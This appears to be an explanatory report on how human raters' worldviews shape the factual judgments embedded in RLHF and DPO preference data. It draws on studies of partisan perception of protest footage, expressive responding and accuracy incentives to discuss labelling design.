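# How Raters' Cultural Identities Shape the Factual Labels in Human Feedback

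## How a rater's judgment becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers pay raters, also called annotators, labellers or crowd workers, to compare the model's answers. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons so that it can score any answer, and adjust the first model until its answers score highly. RLHF follows pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. A model that has only been pre-trained tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, and developers use RLHF to turn it into an assistant.

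Raters express preferences, but they also make many judgments of fact, such as whether an answer is true, what a passage says, or what happens in a video. People differ in worldview, their settled outlook on how society should be ordered, and this could plausibly affect what they think a video shows as well as whether they approve of it. A developer who learns only that two raters disagreed cannot tell whether they saw different things or valued the same thing differently.

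### From instructions to a trained model

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides the process into four steps. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one rater judged the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings (aggregation). They train a reward model on the resulting rankings, then use its scores to fine-tune the language model by reinforcement learning. Before the first step, someone has to write the raters' instructions, and the wording determines which question the raters answer.

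OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an old but well-documented case. To train it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and answers. For another 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Each ranking was converted into pairwise labels, which record which of two outputs the rater preferred. Four outputs give six pairs, and nine give 36. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the preferred output in each pair. The last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher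 scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

If a rater ranks nine answers and puts one last because they wrongly believe it is false, the ranking therefore produces eight comparisons against that answer, all based on the same misreading.

Aggregating several raters' labels might correct such mistakes. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly settle disagreements by majority vote, by averaging or by handing the item to an expert. Ouyang and colleagues mostly did none of these because, to limit costs, they had only one contractor label most comparisons. Raters' disagreements remain in such data, but they are scattered over different prompts, where nobody can recognise them as disagreements. Training the reward model then pools the raters' judgments by fitting one scoring rule to everybody's labels.

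The raters often disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues found that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random two-way choices. They also note that researchers on an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreed with one another at about the same rate, so careless contractors probably don't account for all of the disagreement.

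Many developers now use a shorter route, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is a high reward minus a penalty for drift. For any reward $r$, the model that best meets this goal gives each answer $y$ to a prompt a probability $p_r(y)$ that satisfies

$$\frac{p_r(y)}{p_0(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

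Here $p_0(y)$ is the answer's probability before this stage of training, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ a number, fixed for each prompt, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_r(y)}{p_0(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

$Z$ takes a lot of computation to calculate, but it cancels out in the standard model of preferences, which depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model. Training raises the probability of the answer the rater preferred and lowers that of the other, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order from the rater.

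DPO leaves out the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training among the gains. DPO still uses raters' labels and still assumes that one underlying reward produced them all, so Coyne applies nearly all of his analysis of RLHF to DPO as well. A rater's factual mistake enters training under either method.

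### Where facts enter the feedback

A factual label is a rater's answer to a question of fact, such as whether a claim is true or what a text says, while a value judgment is an answer to a question about what is good, acceptable or preferable. The distinction depends on the question, whatever the topic. An answer to "Did the police use tear gas?" is a factual label even if the subject makes people angry or the answer is wrong.

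Developers sometimes ask for such labels explicitly. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published define a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. In one example from party politics, an output should not state that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison, and if a user asks why she went to jail, the output should reject the premise rather than call the matter unclear. The researchers had settled that fact in advance, but the rater has to judge the accuracy of most claims.

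Error flags are narrower than overall scores. InstructGPT's raters gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and filled in a set of yes-or-no fields, one of which was "hallucination", meaning that the output made up information. On tasks where an answer should use only what the prompt contains, such as summaries, raters flagged hallucinations in 21% of outputs from InstructGPT models and 41% from GPT-3, so this well-known improvement is measured by counting factual labels. Other flags on the form mix fact with value. To decide whether an output "denigrates a protected class", a rater has to work out whom the text is about and what it asserts about them, and then apply some standard of denigration.

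Factual judgments are hardest to see when a rater decides which answer is better. Under the published rules for the final evaluations, the more truthful and harmless output normally ranks higher. The more helpful output wins if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes domain such as medicine or law. A rater who follows these rules has to judge how accurate each output is, how large the gap is, and how much the gap matters, and then record a single rank. Nobody can recover the separate judgments from that rank. When the same project collected its training labels, it told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness, so the same belief about the same error could produce opposite rankings at the two stages.

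Facts also matter in this kind of data. Of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 19.4% were tasks confined to information in the prompt, compared with 7.7% that were requests for opinionated content and 1.1% that were requests for a moral judgment.

### Two disagreements with the same label

Suppose a user uploads a video of a protest outside a town hall and asks whether the police were right to break up the protest. Four imaginary raters watch the video and choose between answer A, that the police were right, and answer B, that they should have let the protest continue.

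Ana and Ben both think the police may clear a crowd only if it keeps people out of a public building. But when they watch the video, Ana sees protesters blocking the door, and Ben sees them standing beside it while visitors walk in. Carla and Dev both see a blocked door, but Carla thinks nobody may block a town hall, while Dev thinks a short blockade is a fair way to protest.

| Rater | Did protesters block the door? | May police clear a blockade? | Preferred answer |
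|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | A |
| Ben | No | Yes | B |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | A |
| Dev | Yes | No | B |

Ana and Ben cast one vote for A and one for B, and so do Carla and Dev. The training data keep only the last column, where the two disagreements are identical. Under DPO, the opposing votes balance when the model's odds of giving A rather than B are the same as before training. Any leaning the model already had therefore survives in both cases, though neither disagreement gives a good reason to keep it.

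Yet the two cases call for different responses. A second camera angle might show that Ana or Ben was wrong, but more footage would not settle the disagreement between Carla and Dev. Perceptual divergence is a difference between groups in the facts they report from identical content, whatever the psychological cause. It would be present if people with Ana's worldview regularly saw a blockade in such videos and people with Ben's regularly did not.

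Raters can also show high agreement on preferences while disagreeing deeply about what happened. A fifth rater might see an open door but believe that the police may clear any protest that lacks a permit. This rater would pick A, as Ana does, but disagree with her about both the video and the principle.

The table is simpler than real cases. "Blocking" is ambiguous, so Ana and Ben might have seen the same people in the same places but disagreed about what counts as blocking. Asking whether anyone who tried to enter failed to get in would leave less room for this. How far a disagreement counts as perceptual therefore depends partly on how carefully the question is worded.

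### What the rater is there to do

Whether a developer should treat Ben's label as an error depends on what the developer hired Ben for. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case themselves. The right label is the one the designers would have given. Disagreement is noise, the designers may overrule any rater, and the obvious check is to compare raters' answers with the designers' own. If the designers see a blockade, Ben's label counts as wrong. But if the designers have misread the video, the check will confirm their mistake. Coyne allows for designers whose aim is to get the facts right. They should choose raters for their ability to find the truth rather than to imitate designers.

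Raters may instead supply evidence, and what a disagreement means then depends on what the evidence is about. If it concerns a fact independent of anyone's opinion, somebody is mistaken. Coyne thinks a plain yes-or-no verdict can be defensible in this case because, by reasoning that goes back to Condorcet, a majority is more reliable than one rater if raters are independent and each is right more often than not. With 11 independent raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. The weakest assumption here is independence. If a shared worldview leads all 11 to misread the same videos in the same way, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater.

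When the evidence concerns what a community believes or finds offensive, disagreement among raters is part of what developers want to measure. A 60–40 split should be recorded as 60–40, because a majority vote would discard that information. Treating facts the same way would be a mistake. As Rafailov and colleagues note, a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

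Authority is the most unusual of the three. Under it, raters' judgments count because of who the raters are, a random or representative group that acts as a sort of "mini-legislature". A rater who disagrees with the majority has made no error, just as a legislator who votes with the minority has made none. Disagreements therefore need a fair rule to settle them, and measures of inter-rater agreement, which show how much more often raters give the same label than they would by chance, are not suitable tests of quality.

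In the protest case, this suggests treating Ana and Ben as witnesses and Carla and Dev as members of a public. With a single preference label, the developer has to treat all four alike. Coyne proposes separating the dimensions of a judgment and handling each under the model that suits it.

His own examples show how easily the dimensions are confused. He treats the accuracy of a medication dose as a matter of evidence. He treats whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer as a matter of authority, while granting that who won is an objective fact. This is defensible as long as the vote concerns the model's conduct. A representative panel can have standing to decide whether a chatbot discusses an election, but not who won it, and a rater with a strong view of the election may not keep the two questions separate.

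Actual projects also mix the models. Coyne classes InstructGPT under extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened contractors for agreement with themselves. But he points out that raters told to check whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" are left unsure whether to apply company policy, their own judgment or the community's standards. He suggests that this may partly explain why agreement is often low. No experiment supports this conjecture, but it matters for any claim about perception because two raters can see the same thing and still label it differently if they thought they were answering different questions.

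The way raters are paid can also make labels less reliable. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found that the field commonly treats disagreement as noise. It cites studies in which raters reported that departing from the instructions led to rejected payments and platform-wide penalties, so they learned to give the answer they thought the client wanted. The review is qualitative and doesn't estimate how often this happens. When it does, a label records the rater's guess about what the client wants, and agreement between raters may show little more than that they made the same guess.

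### Who supplies the feedback

The early projects published at least some information about their raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes a voluntary survey of its labellers, who came from a range of nationalities and backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, 19 contractors answered a similar survey: 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American (about four, four and three people). Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The published answers cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics, religion or values.

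In the paper, a separate group of raters who skipped the screening test for agreement with the researchers agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group, at 77% against 73%. If anything, this suggests that screening did not remove the people who saw things differently. However, both groups came through the same vendors, and nobody chose either group to differ in outlook.

These details are now old, and the laboratories' current documents reveal less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company and its vendors create data for many kinds of tasks, and that "experienced professionals" helped produce examples of real-world knowledge work. It also lists users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their settings and opt-outs. It does not disclose how many raters there were, where they lived or who they were.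 OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refer in the same general terms to information from users, human trainers and researchers.

According to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic engages people through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. At least one leading laboratory therefore still buys human preference labels. The passage lists requirements on pay and working conditions but omits the workers' number, countries and demographics.

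It is harder to establish how far AI-generated feedback has replaced those labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the answers in place of a person. Coyne calls it a major new trend and cites early studies in which it matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks at much lower cost. In one version, constitutional AI, the model judges answers by written principles that people chose. Anthropic trains its models towards the values in such a constitution and uses synthetic data from other models, and OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the generators of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. In describing its training data, neither company gives the share of preference labels that come from models. That share can't be inferred from the use of synthetic data, because a model that writes training examples doesn't necessarily judge them.

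Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards raters checking labels that a model has already proposed, and they warn that the proposed label anchors the rater's own reading. Such a rater would watch the protest video after learning that the model had labeled the door as blocked.

Even full automation would leave human judgments of fact in the system, but they would enter earlier, during pre-training. According to Coyne, a model that decides whether a principle applies to an answer draws on evidence in its pre-training text, which people wrote. If those people described the same events differently depending on their worldviews, the model learned from their descriptions, and there is no rater for a developer to ask what they saw.

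## People with different worldviews report different events from the same footage

Real viewers also disagree about what footage shows, as Ana and Ben did about whether anyone in the protest video blocked the door. The best-known early experiment on such disagreements used a football match. In November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in a game that left Princeton's star player with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player with a broken leg, and each college's newspaper blamed the other's team. For *They Saw a Game*, Hastorf and Cantril (1954) showed a film of the match to 48 Dartmouth students and 49 Princeton students, who marked each infraction as they watched. On average, Dartmouth students counted 4.4 infractions by Princeton's team and Princeton students counted 4.2. But Dartmouth students counted 4.3 by Dartmouth's team, while Princeton students counted 9.8.

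A Dartmouth alumnus who previewed the film saw so little foul play that he sent a telegram asking for the part he thought was missing. A college official seems to have assured him that he had the whole film, according to *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024) from Dartmouth's Rauner Library.

The students had chosen their colleges, though, and had heard weeks of argument about the match before the screenings. Marking an infraction is also partly a judgment, so one student might mark a late tackle that another saw just as clearly but let pass.

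### One video and two stories

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) ran a much better controlled test in *They Saw a Protest*. They study cultural cognition, their term for how people's group commitments unconsciously influence what they believe the facts are.

The researchers measured worldview on two scales. The scale from hierarchy to egalitarianism measures how far people think authority should follow social rank. The scale from individualism to communitarianism measures how far they think the community should look after people's needs and interfere with their choices. Combining the scales gives four outlooks. A hierarchical individualist, for example, believes authority should follow visible rank and dislikes collective interference with the people who hold it, while an egalitarian communitarian wants less rigid ranks and more collective care.

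About 200 American adults from a demographically diverse panel served as mock jurors in a case where protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened bystanders and kept them out of a building, which the protesters denied. Every juror watched the same footage, reported what it showed, and decided whether the protesters had broken a law against obstructing or intimidating people at the premises.

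Half the jurors heard that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside an abortion clinic. The other half heard that the demonstrators were outside a campus military recruitment centre, protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then barred openly gay and lesbian people from the US armed forces.

The demonstrators were doing neither. According to *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, a blog post from the team's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, the researchers couldn't find stock footage that would fit both stories, because the two kinds of protester tend to look very different. Then members of the Westboro Baptist Church, known for its anti-gay pickets, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew a large counterdemonstration. The researchers cut their video from 90 minutes of footage and tested it on a group of judges and lawyers to check that viewers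 would believe either story.

The table gives the share of each group who reported that the protesters blocked pedestrians.

| Outlook | Told "abortion clinic" | Told "recruitment centre" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | +35 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | −31 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | +21 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | −21 |

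Answers about whether protesters screamed in pedestrians' faces followed a similar pattern.

Three of the four groups changed their majority answer when the story changed. Hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists disagreed under both stories, but in opposite directions. The other two groups were only six points apart on the clinic but 48 points apart on the recruitment centre. This is why the Cultural Cognition Project objects when commentators describe its groups as liberals and conservatives. If the four groups were the same size, combining them into one hierarchical and one egalitarian group would leave a gap of about 15 points at the clinic, compared with 37 points between hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists. A developer who recorded only raters' political party might miss much of the disagreement.

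Pooling all four groups would hide even more. With equal group sizes, 58% of jurors saw blocking at the clinic and 59% saw it at the recruitment centre. Someone looking only at the totals would conclude that the story made no difference.

The individual percentages are rough. If two hundred people were spread evenly over four outlooks and two stories, each combination would have about 25 people, and even the 35-point shift would have a margin of error of about 26 points either way. The pattern across groups is better evidence than any single percentage. The article's introduction, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, overstates the result when it says that egalitarian individualists "overwhelmingly dismissed" blocking at the recruitment centre, since 45% of them reported it.

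People with different worldviews can also agree on many points. In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) showed 1,350 Americans a video of a police chase. The viewers divided sharply along cultural lines, but a majority still agreed on the key issues.

### What changing only the stated cause gains

If every juror had been told that the protest was about abortion, hierarchical communitarians would still have reported much less blocking than egalitarian individualists, but perhaps only because they used the word "blocking" more strictly, were more tolerant of protests in general, or paid less attention to the video.

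Any habit of that kind should push a group's answers the same way under both stories, so it can't explain why hierarchical communitarians reported the least blocking of the four groups at the clinic and nearly the most at the recruitment centre. The researchers assigned the stories and used the same footage for both, so the shift must have come from what viewers were told the protest was about, apart from chance differences between the two halves of each group.

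Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, recommends this design for the whole field. Experimenters hold one piece of evidence fixed, vary what accepting it would mean for a person's group, and compare the weight different groups give it. He also advises sorting people by outlook instead of by their existing opinion on the disputed fact, which makes group loyalty harder to confuse with attachment to that opinion.

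Researchers can't assign worldviews at random, so religion, region or choice of news might explain the differences instead. Kahan accepts this, and treats culture, party and religion alike as "imperfect proxies" for a shared disposition that nobody observes directly. The experiment also can't show which jurors were right. The event they judged had not happened at either place, and the comparison measures only how far their judgments diverged.

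"Blocking" is ambiguous here too, so jurors may have applied the word more leniently when they liked the cause. The results for screaming make it less likely that this fully explains the disagreement, because whether somebody screamed in a person's face is less open to interpretation.

### Events that never happened

Asking about things that are definitely not in the footage removes some of this doubt. Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021), in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, used an 87-second compilation from the Women's March in Washington on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. Their final sample was 351 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, of whom 109 had voted for Trump or would have, and 242 had not.

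After watching the clip, participants reported how many times they had seen each of 15 things. Nine of these, such as fights, were absent from the footage and would have reflected badly on the marchers. Two more were absent but neutral, and the other four were present. Two independent coders had checked the footage and agreed completely about what was absent.

Trump supporters reported an average of 1.61 of the nine negative false events, against 0.90 for everyone else. The groups hardly differed on the neutral false events (0.70 each) or the real ones (1.98 against 2.16, which is within chance). These are some of the shares who reported seeing a thing at least once:

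| Item | In the clip? | Trump supporters | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People breaking windows | No | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| People burning things | No | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Fights or brawls | No | 11.9% | 5.0% |
| Misspelled signs | No | 36.7% | 20.3% |
| People wearing masks | No | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| Signs with cartoons | No | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| Signs or chants with curse words | Yes | 43.1% | 33.1% |
| Pink "pussy" hats | Yes | 62.4% | 68.2% |

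Most people in both groups, 86% of Trump supporters and 95% of the others, correctly reported no window-breaking. The difference between the groups was statistically reliable for five of the nine negative items, but not for the one about masks.

The false reports also came disproportionately from a few people. If participants had made each of the nine reports independently, the standard deviation among Trump supporters would have been about 1.1. It was 2.7, so a minority must have claimed to see many things that weren't there. This suggests that the difference in averages reflects a small number of very wrong accounts more than a slight bias in everyone's. General carelessness among Trump supporters doesn't explain this well, because they were no more likely than others to report pets or cartoons.

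The errors both groups shared were often larger than the difference between them. The coders counted about 106 pink hats, but Trump supporters reported 17 on average and the others 22, and about a third of all participants reported none. A majority vote over the whole sample would have been right about the windows, but it would have wrongly labelled the clip as containing cartoon signs and no curse words.

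Even a panel made up entirely of Trump supporters would have voted that nobody broke a window, whereas in *They Saw a Protest* the majority answer depended on who was on the panel. But voting only helps if there are several raters, and most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT had one. A single rater drawn from this sample would have about a 14% or 5% chance of giving a false label for broken windows, depending on which candidate the rater voted for.

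Such errors could also affect value judgments. In Hennessey and colleagues' statistical model, reporting more false events was associated with calling the protest more extreme, which was associated with less support for the movement. A rater who fit this pattern would give a low score to an answer that praised the march, partly because they mistakenly believed there had been a fire. But the data are correlational, as the researchers stress, so people who already disliked the movement may have been more likely to report fires.

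Participants in the experiment watched only one protest, which was left-leaning. Hennessey and colleagues expect that liberals would make the same kind of mistake about a conservative protest. They cite a meta-analysis that found nearly equal partisan bias in liberals and conservatives (correlations of 0.24 and 0.26), which supports their prediction only indirectly.

### Seeing and remembering

Worldview could affect what people notice. A viewer who expects trouble from a crowd may watch the people nearest the door and miss the visitors walking in behind them. Among these experiments, the football study best supports this, because the students marked infractions while the film was running and had little time to forget anything. Hastorf and Cantril thought that people pick out the events that have some significance for them. But they measured marks on a questionnaire, which don't show whether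 Princeton students noticed more Dartmouth fouls than Dartmouth students did or noticed the same ones and judged them more strictly.

Attention explains the Women's March results less well. It can affect which things on the screen a viewer notices, but it can't explain why someone would report a broken window when the footage shows none. A viewer might mistake some other movement for a window breaking, but memory and guesswork seem more likely explanations. Participants answered after the clip had ended, and their counts of hats show how little detail they remembered. When asked about broken windows, someone who vaguely remembers an angry crowd may answer based on what such crowds usually do.

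If attention is the problem in a labelling task, a developer could direct raters to a specific part of the video, let them replay it, and ask them to mark the second when an event happens. If memory is the problem, keeping the content on screen while raters answer may be enough. Much text annotation already does this, so the Women's March figures may overstate how often raters would report something that isn't in a text they can still see. The figures are a better guide to tasks in which raters watch a long video or read a long conversation and then fill in a form.

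### Prior beliefs and ambiguous footage

People can also reach different conclusions from the same footage without misreading it at all. In his 2016 essay Kahan sets out the standard rule for updating a belief, Bayes' theorem, in terms of odds:

$$\text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} = \text{posterior odds}.$$

The prior odds measure how probable a person thought a claim was before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the evidence fits the claim than the alternative. Multiplying the two gives the odds the person should hold afterwards.

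Two viewers might see a blurry shot of protesters standing close to a door and agree that such a shot is twice as likely if the protesters are blocking the door as if they are not. One viewer thinks protesters of this kind block doors two times in three, so the shot moves her odds from 2:1 to 4:1, and she is 80% sure of a blockade. The other thinks they do it one time in five, so his odds move from 1:4 to 1:2, and he is 33% sure. If a form allows only yes or no, she will tick yes and he will tick no, although both gave the shot the same weight.

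Kahan uses similar arithmetic to warn against a common kind of experiment. His imaginary participants read a study whose findings are three times more likely if humans are causing climate change than if they are not, and all of them agree on that weight. Daphne, a Democrat, starts with odds of 0.5:1 that humans are responsible and moves to 1.5:1, so she changes her mind. Rita, a Republican, moves from 0.01:1 to 0.03:1 and remains almost certain that humans are not responsible. Two other Republicans, Ron and Rose, had already read the study and taken it into account, so their odds stay the same. A researcher who counted only how many people in each party accepted the claim would find a wider gap between the parties and might blame bias, even though no one in the example is biased.

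In Kahan's account, reasoning is biased when something other than the quality of the evidence determines the likelihood ratio, which is the weight a person gives that evidence. In confirmation bias, the person's existing opinion determines it. In politically motivated reasoning, the person gives evidence whatever weight will keep their beliefs in line with their group's. The two look much the same to an observer because group loyalty has usually shaped the existing opinion as well.

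The protest-video experiment less clearly rules out unbiased use of prior beliefs. Kahan argues that mock jurors have had no meaningful exposure to evidence on the contested facts, so the experiment itself must have produced their beliefs. This is right about the particular protest, which none of them had seen, but a juror may still have firm views about how anti-abortion protesters or student protesters usually behave. Changing the stated cause changed both which side the juror wanted to win and which of these general views applied. Either change could produce the reversals in the table.

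An experiment could separate motivated reasoning from prior beliefs by changing people's stake in a fact without changing their beliefs about it. Kahan describes one that came close, though it used written evidence rather than video. He and several colleagues gave some participants information on geoengineering, meaning technical fixes for a warming climate that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. Others read about the need for tighter emission limits. People with pro-market views, who tended to doubt climate change, rated evidence of warming as considerably stronger if they had read about geoengineering, while people with anti-market views rated it as weaker. It is hard to see why geoengineering research should change how likely warming is, so this result favours motivated reasoning over prior beliefs as the explanation.

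Clearer footage could provide another test. Suppose a shot of people with linked arms across the whole doorway is 100 times as likely with a blockade as without one. The two viewers above would end up 99.5% and 96% sure of a blockade, and both would tick yes. If a gap of Kahan's size remained on footage this clear, honest use of prior beliefs would explain it poorly.

Raters have to use outside knowledge to judge whether a claim is true, but they should keep it out of their reports of what a video shows, because a developer who wants to know how often such protesters block doors can find better sources than a rater's hunch. Shared prior beliefs also undermine majority voting, which relies on raters making independent judgments. Hiding the cause of the protest, where possible, should shrink the gap between groups' reports, whether prior beliefs or group loyalty produced it. Asking where people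 were standing before asking whether they blocked anyone should also shrink the gap, though probably by less, because raters still know whose protest it is.

### Loyal answers and payment for accuracy

Some participants may report events they don't believe they saw. This would be expressive responding, which means giving an insincere answer to show loyalty to a group. Hennessey and colleagues describe a possible example. In a 2018 experiment, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations, and some committed Trump supporters picked Trump's plainly smaller crowd as the larger one.

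Memory can't explain that answer if the photographs are in view, and prior beliefs can have little influence when the difference is so obvious. Loyalty is the most natural explanation, but it doesn't necessarily explain the Women's March reports, since people answered questions about details after the video had ended. Hennessey and colleagues concede that they can't tell sincere false memories from political statements. They also asked people about their ideology and vote just before the video, which may have made them think about party loyalty. Kahan raises a related worry about a 1979 death penalty experiment, whose participants had just stated their views on capital punishment and may have felt obliged to defend them.

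Researchers test for expressive responding, in which people knowingly give false answers to support their side, by paying for correct answers. The payment should persuade at least some of these people to answer truthfully. Participants in Hennessey and colleagues' experiment earned one dollar whatever they answered, so they lost no money by giving a false answer that supported their side.

Early experiments that paid people for correct answers suggested that partisans often answer to cheer for their side rather than to report what they believe. *Do you really believe that?* (Farjam and Bravo, 2024) cites work by John Bullock and colleagues in which small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on questions of political fact. It also describes an experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews in which partisans'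 answers differed less when people answered alone than when they voted anonymously as part of a group. A rater who knows that a majority vote will settle each item is in much the same position as a voter, since one answer given out of loyalty is unlikely to change the outcome.

In their own experiment, Farjam and Bravo recruited 902 American workers on Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one topic. Some first said how far they agreed that US temperatures had risen "drastically" in a century, and others that areas with more Black residents generally had higher crime rates. Everyone then estimated a related official figure within 60 seconds, for a bonus of up to $2 that shrank as the error grew. On temperature, supporters of different parties disagreed about the opening statement, but their paid estimates didn't detectably differ. On race and crime, their paid estimates still differed.

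This can't be attributed to the money alone, because the question changed at the same time. Two people who both think that temperatures rose by two degrees may disagree about whether that is drastic. However, Farjam and Bravo found that a small group with extreme responses accounted for much of the divide in the unpaid answers, and that this group was absent from the paid estimates. The group resembles the minority who reported many false events at the Women's March, although nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

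For *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) wrote 20 tweet-length statements about little-known social science findings and reversed half of them to make them false. Liberal and conservative participants judged each statement true or false. In one experiment with 350 people, half received a flat fee, while the rest gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each mistake.

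Payment reduced the partisan gap by about a third. Unpaid participants accepted 68% of true statements that suited their politics and 40% of those that didn't, compared with 66% and 47% among those who were paid. A second experiment, with 402 people, raised the stakes to $1.50 gained or lost per answer, but the gap shrank by only 22%. Participants who could have earned more by setting their politics aside gave up an average of $7.20 each, over half of the available bonus. The second experiment used a different recruitment platform, so it doesn't show that larger payments work less well, but it makes it hard to argue that the gap persisted in the first experiment because ten cents was too little.

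In a third experiment, 592 participants could avoid any risk by rating a statement false, which neither earned nor cost them anything. Those who were unsure and guessing in line with their politics should have done this more often when the penalty for wrongly accepting a statement was large. The gap shrank by between 25% and 44% but remained under every version of the payments. Stein and colleagues infer that people held many of these mistaken beliefs with confidence.

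Between two thirds and four fifths of the gap therefore remained when participants were paid in the first two experiments. This is probably the best available estimate of how much disagreement is sincere, but it could be too high or too low. It would be too high if some people valued loyalty more than $1.50, and too low if others gave the answers they expected social scientists to believe. Payment can also make people try harder, so some of the reduction may not come from people giving up insincere answers. Participants had little means of checking the statements, which were new claims, whereas an honest viewer of a short clip can be sure that no window broke, so payment might remove more of the gap for video.

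A developer who suspects expressive responding could mix in some items with known answers and pay a bonus for getting them right. But raters who already try to guess what the client wants, as Munir and colleagues describe, will treat a bonus for "correct" answers as another clue to the client's views. Their labels may then converge even though their beliefs haven't changed. This risk is lower for items that anyone can check against the footage than for items on which the client merely has an opinion.

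### Replications and contrary results

Related claims about motivated reasoning have not all held up. One is motivated numeracy, the idea that people who reason well with numbers use that ability selectively to protect beliefs they value. If that were true, hiring more capable raters could widen the gaps between groups. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) retested the claim, which Kahan and three colleagues had introduced in 2017. Participants' answers did lean towards their politics, but the replication found no good evidence that the lean grew with numeracy as the theory predicts. The result gives developers little reason to fear that more capable raters will widen the gaps, though those raters may still lean towards their politics.

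Hennessey and colleagues' experiment is closer to an extension of *They Saw a Protest* than to a replication, because all the participants watched a march for the same cause. Its use of paid online workers is also open to objection. Kahan considers Mechanical Turk workers unsuitable for this kind of research because they lean left, many have taken part in hundreds of studies, and the conservatives among them may be unlike conservatives elsewhere. That is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about Americans in general, but it matters less here because this report is about paid online raters, and a sample of paid online workers may resemble them more closely than a national panel would.

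*Double Standards in Judging Collective Action* (Reimer, Branković and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which 2,776 people judged whether controversial protest actions, such as blocking a road, were acceptable. Their answers are value judgments. The questions stated what the protesters had done, so participants didn't have to work it out from footage.

The researchers modelled the probability that person $j$ finds action $i$ acceptable as

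$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta_j + \beta_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ measures how accepting the person is of protest actions in general, $\beta_i$ measures how acceptable the action is, and $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the action separates accepting people from unaccepting ones. A double standard appears as a change in $\theta$ when the cause changes but the list of actions stays the same.

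Progressives favoured their own side in all three experiments, accepting more actions on behalf of workers' rights, defunding the police or abortion rights than on behalf of causes they opposed. Conservatives accepted somewhat more from protesters who wanted to restrict abortion than from those on the other side, but they judged actions by both sides of the police funding debate equally unacceptable. The researchers found no consistent favouritism by class, race or gender.

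This differs from *They Saw a Protest*, where the answers of all four cultural groups shifted with the cause. The experiments used different causes, measures of outlook and questions, so they don't contradict each other. But Reimer and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for some of the earlier shifts. Someone who accepts a sit-in at a doorway for one cause but not another may use the word "blocked" only for the second. That disagreement would be like the one between Carla and Dev, who saw the same blockade and valued it differently, even though the form records it as a factual disagreement.

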